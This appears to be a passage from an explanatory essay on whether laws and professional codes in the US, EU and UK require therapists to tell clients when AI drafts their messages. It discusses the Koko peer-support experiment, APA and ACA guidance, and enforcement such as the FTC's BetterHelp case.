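Ruth's email falls outside all four duties. Ana is corresponding with Ruth rather than a chatbot, Ruth didn't build the program, and a private email doesn't inform the public. The Illinois ban on "detecting" emotions might be a problem for Ruth there, but the AI Act's rule on emotion recognition covers only inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The supplier of the model might have to mark its text, but an ordinary email program wouldn't show Ana the mark. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of existing systems more time to introduce such marks, which doesn't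 affect a therapist's duties to clients.

The fourth duty has an exception for reviewed text, similar to the one in AB 3030. The exception works reasonably well for newspapers, because readers want to know that an editor is responsible for an article and seldom care who typed it. It fits therapy less well, because Ana cares about the thinking behind a reply as well as who is responsible for it.

If Ruth's clinic ran the model on its own computers, Ana might never hear about it. If Ruth sent the email to an outside company, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, would require her to tell Ana which recipients, or kinds of recipient, get her personal data. Ruth would also need a specific legal ground for processing health data, which has extra protection. That ground could be Ana's explicit consent or the provision of care under a duty of secrecy. A client who read the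 privacy notice carefully could work out that AI has some part in her therapist's messages, but not which ones.

### Why the Koko experiment would escape

Almost none of these laws would have stopped Koko's trial of GPT-3 drafts. The Illinois act exempts peer support, which it defines as help from people with "lived experience of mental health conditions", offered "without clinical intervention". Koko's helpers were fellow users, so the exemption seems to cover them. California's vetoed bill contained the same exemption.

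Colorado has no such exemption, but its limits on AI drafts apply only to people the state allows to provide psychotherapy. Its rule on deceptive practices covers false suggestions that a *licensed* person is involved, whereas Koko promised "real people". The chatbot laws in Utah and Maine, and the EU's rule on chatbots, deal with people who mistake a program for a person, but Koko's recipients got messages from a person who had chosen to send what GPT-3 wrote.

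Lawmakers had a reason to exempt peer support, since friends, support groups and churches comfort people every day without a licence, and regulating their messages would do more harm than good. The exemption makes less sense for a company that provides the software, writes the promise about real people and offers the drafts to thousands of helpers at once. A narrower exemption could have spared the helpers and still required the company to disclose.

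It is less clear how the Illinois law applies to crisis lines. Their volunteers needn't have lived experience of mental illness, so they may not count as peer support. The law's definition of therapy covers services meant to "improve" someone's mental health, which could include a conversation with a crisis counsellor. If it does, a line staffed by unlicensed volunteers would have a legal problem whether or not it used AI, which suggests that lawmakers didn't intend that result. If the definition excludes these conversations, the line may give its volunteers AI-written drafts without limit.

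### What professional bodies ask

Professional codes cover some of what the statutes miss, since most start from what a client should know. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain the nature of therapy, the involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality as early as feasible. Those who work by electronic means must also tell clients about the risks to privacy. The 2017 text predates language models, and the association has had a task force working on a replacement. "Third parties" presumably meant insurers, courts and parents, but the term also fits an AI company that receives a client's email reasonably well.

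The association is more direct in its June 2025 guidance on AI. It asks psychologists to tell clients how and why they use AI tools, seek informed consent, and check what the tools produce. The guidance isn't binding like an ethics code, but a licensing board could refer to it when deciding what a careful psychologist would have done. It also weakens the argument that professional custom allows psychologists to use AI without telling clients.

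The American Counseling Association's 2014 code lists "the role of technology" among the things counsellors must explain to clients. A counsellor who uses a program to draft personal messages to clients would find it hard to argue that its role needs no explanation. The code also requires counsellors to warn clients that other people, such as technical staff, may have access to electronic messages.

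British law leaves more to professional codes. Anyone can call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist, because the law doesn't protect those titles as it does "clinical psychologist". Members of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy must follow its Ethical Framework, which asks them to be honest with clients and to discuss known risks of the work openly. A client could cite it in a complaint about undisclosed AI-drafted messages. If the therapist belongs to no professional body, the client can rely only on general law, including the British version of the European privacy rules.

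These codes set only general duties, so a psychologist may sincerely believe that a sentence about "secure digital tools" covers her use of ChatGPT, and nothing in the code rules this out. The proposed guidelines for mental health clinicians would rule it out if they became binding.

### Enforcement

In Illinois, the department that licenses therapists can investigate violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. If each message counted separately, a platform that sent thousands of unlawful drafts could owe a great deal. In Colorado, a therapist who breaks the act also breaks the law that governs her licence, so her board can discipline her. Companies there that misrepresent their AI face the state's consumer protection law. AB 1979 gives California's medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who break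 its new rules, and lets licensing boards seek injunctions when a clinic has AI do work that requires a licence.

Regulators depend heavily on complaints, however, and clients, who are best placed to report a violation, can't complain about drafts they don't know exist. Ana would find out only if she noticed an odd phrase, as some clients have, or if her therapist told her. Illinois and Colorado restrict what therapists may do with AI, but neither gives clients a right to know who drafted their messages.

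Regulators can also use older laws against deception, which don't depend on the categories of therapeutic work. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million because it had shared clients' health information with advertisers, including Facebook, after promising to keep it private. That case concerned data rather than AI-written messages, but the commission relied on the gap between what the company promised and what it did. There would be a similar gap if a platform advertised replies from "your own therapist" and had software write them. The Illinois exemption for peer support wouldn't protect the platform, because it applies only to the Illinois act.
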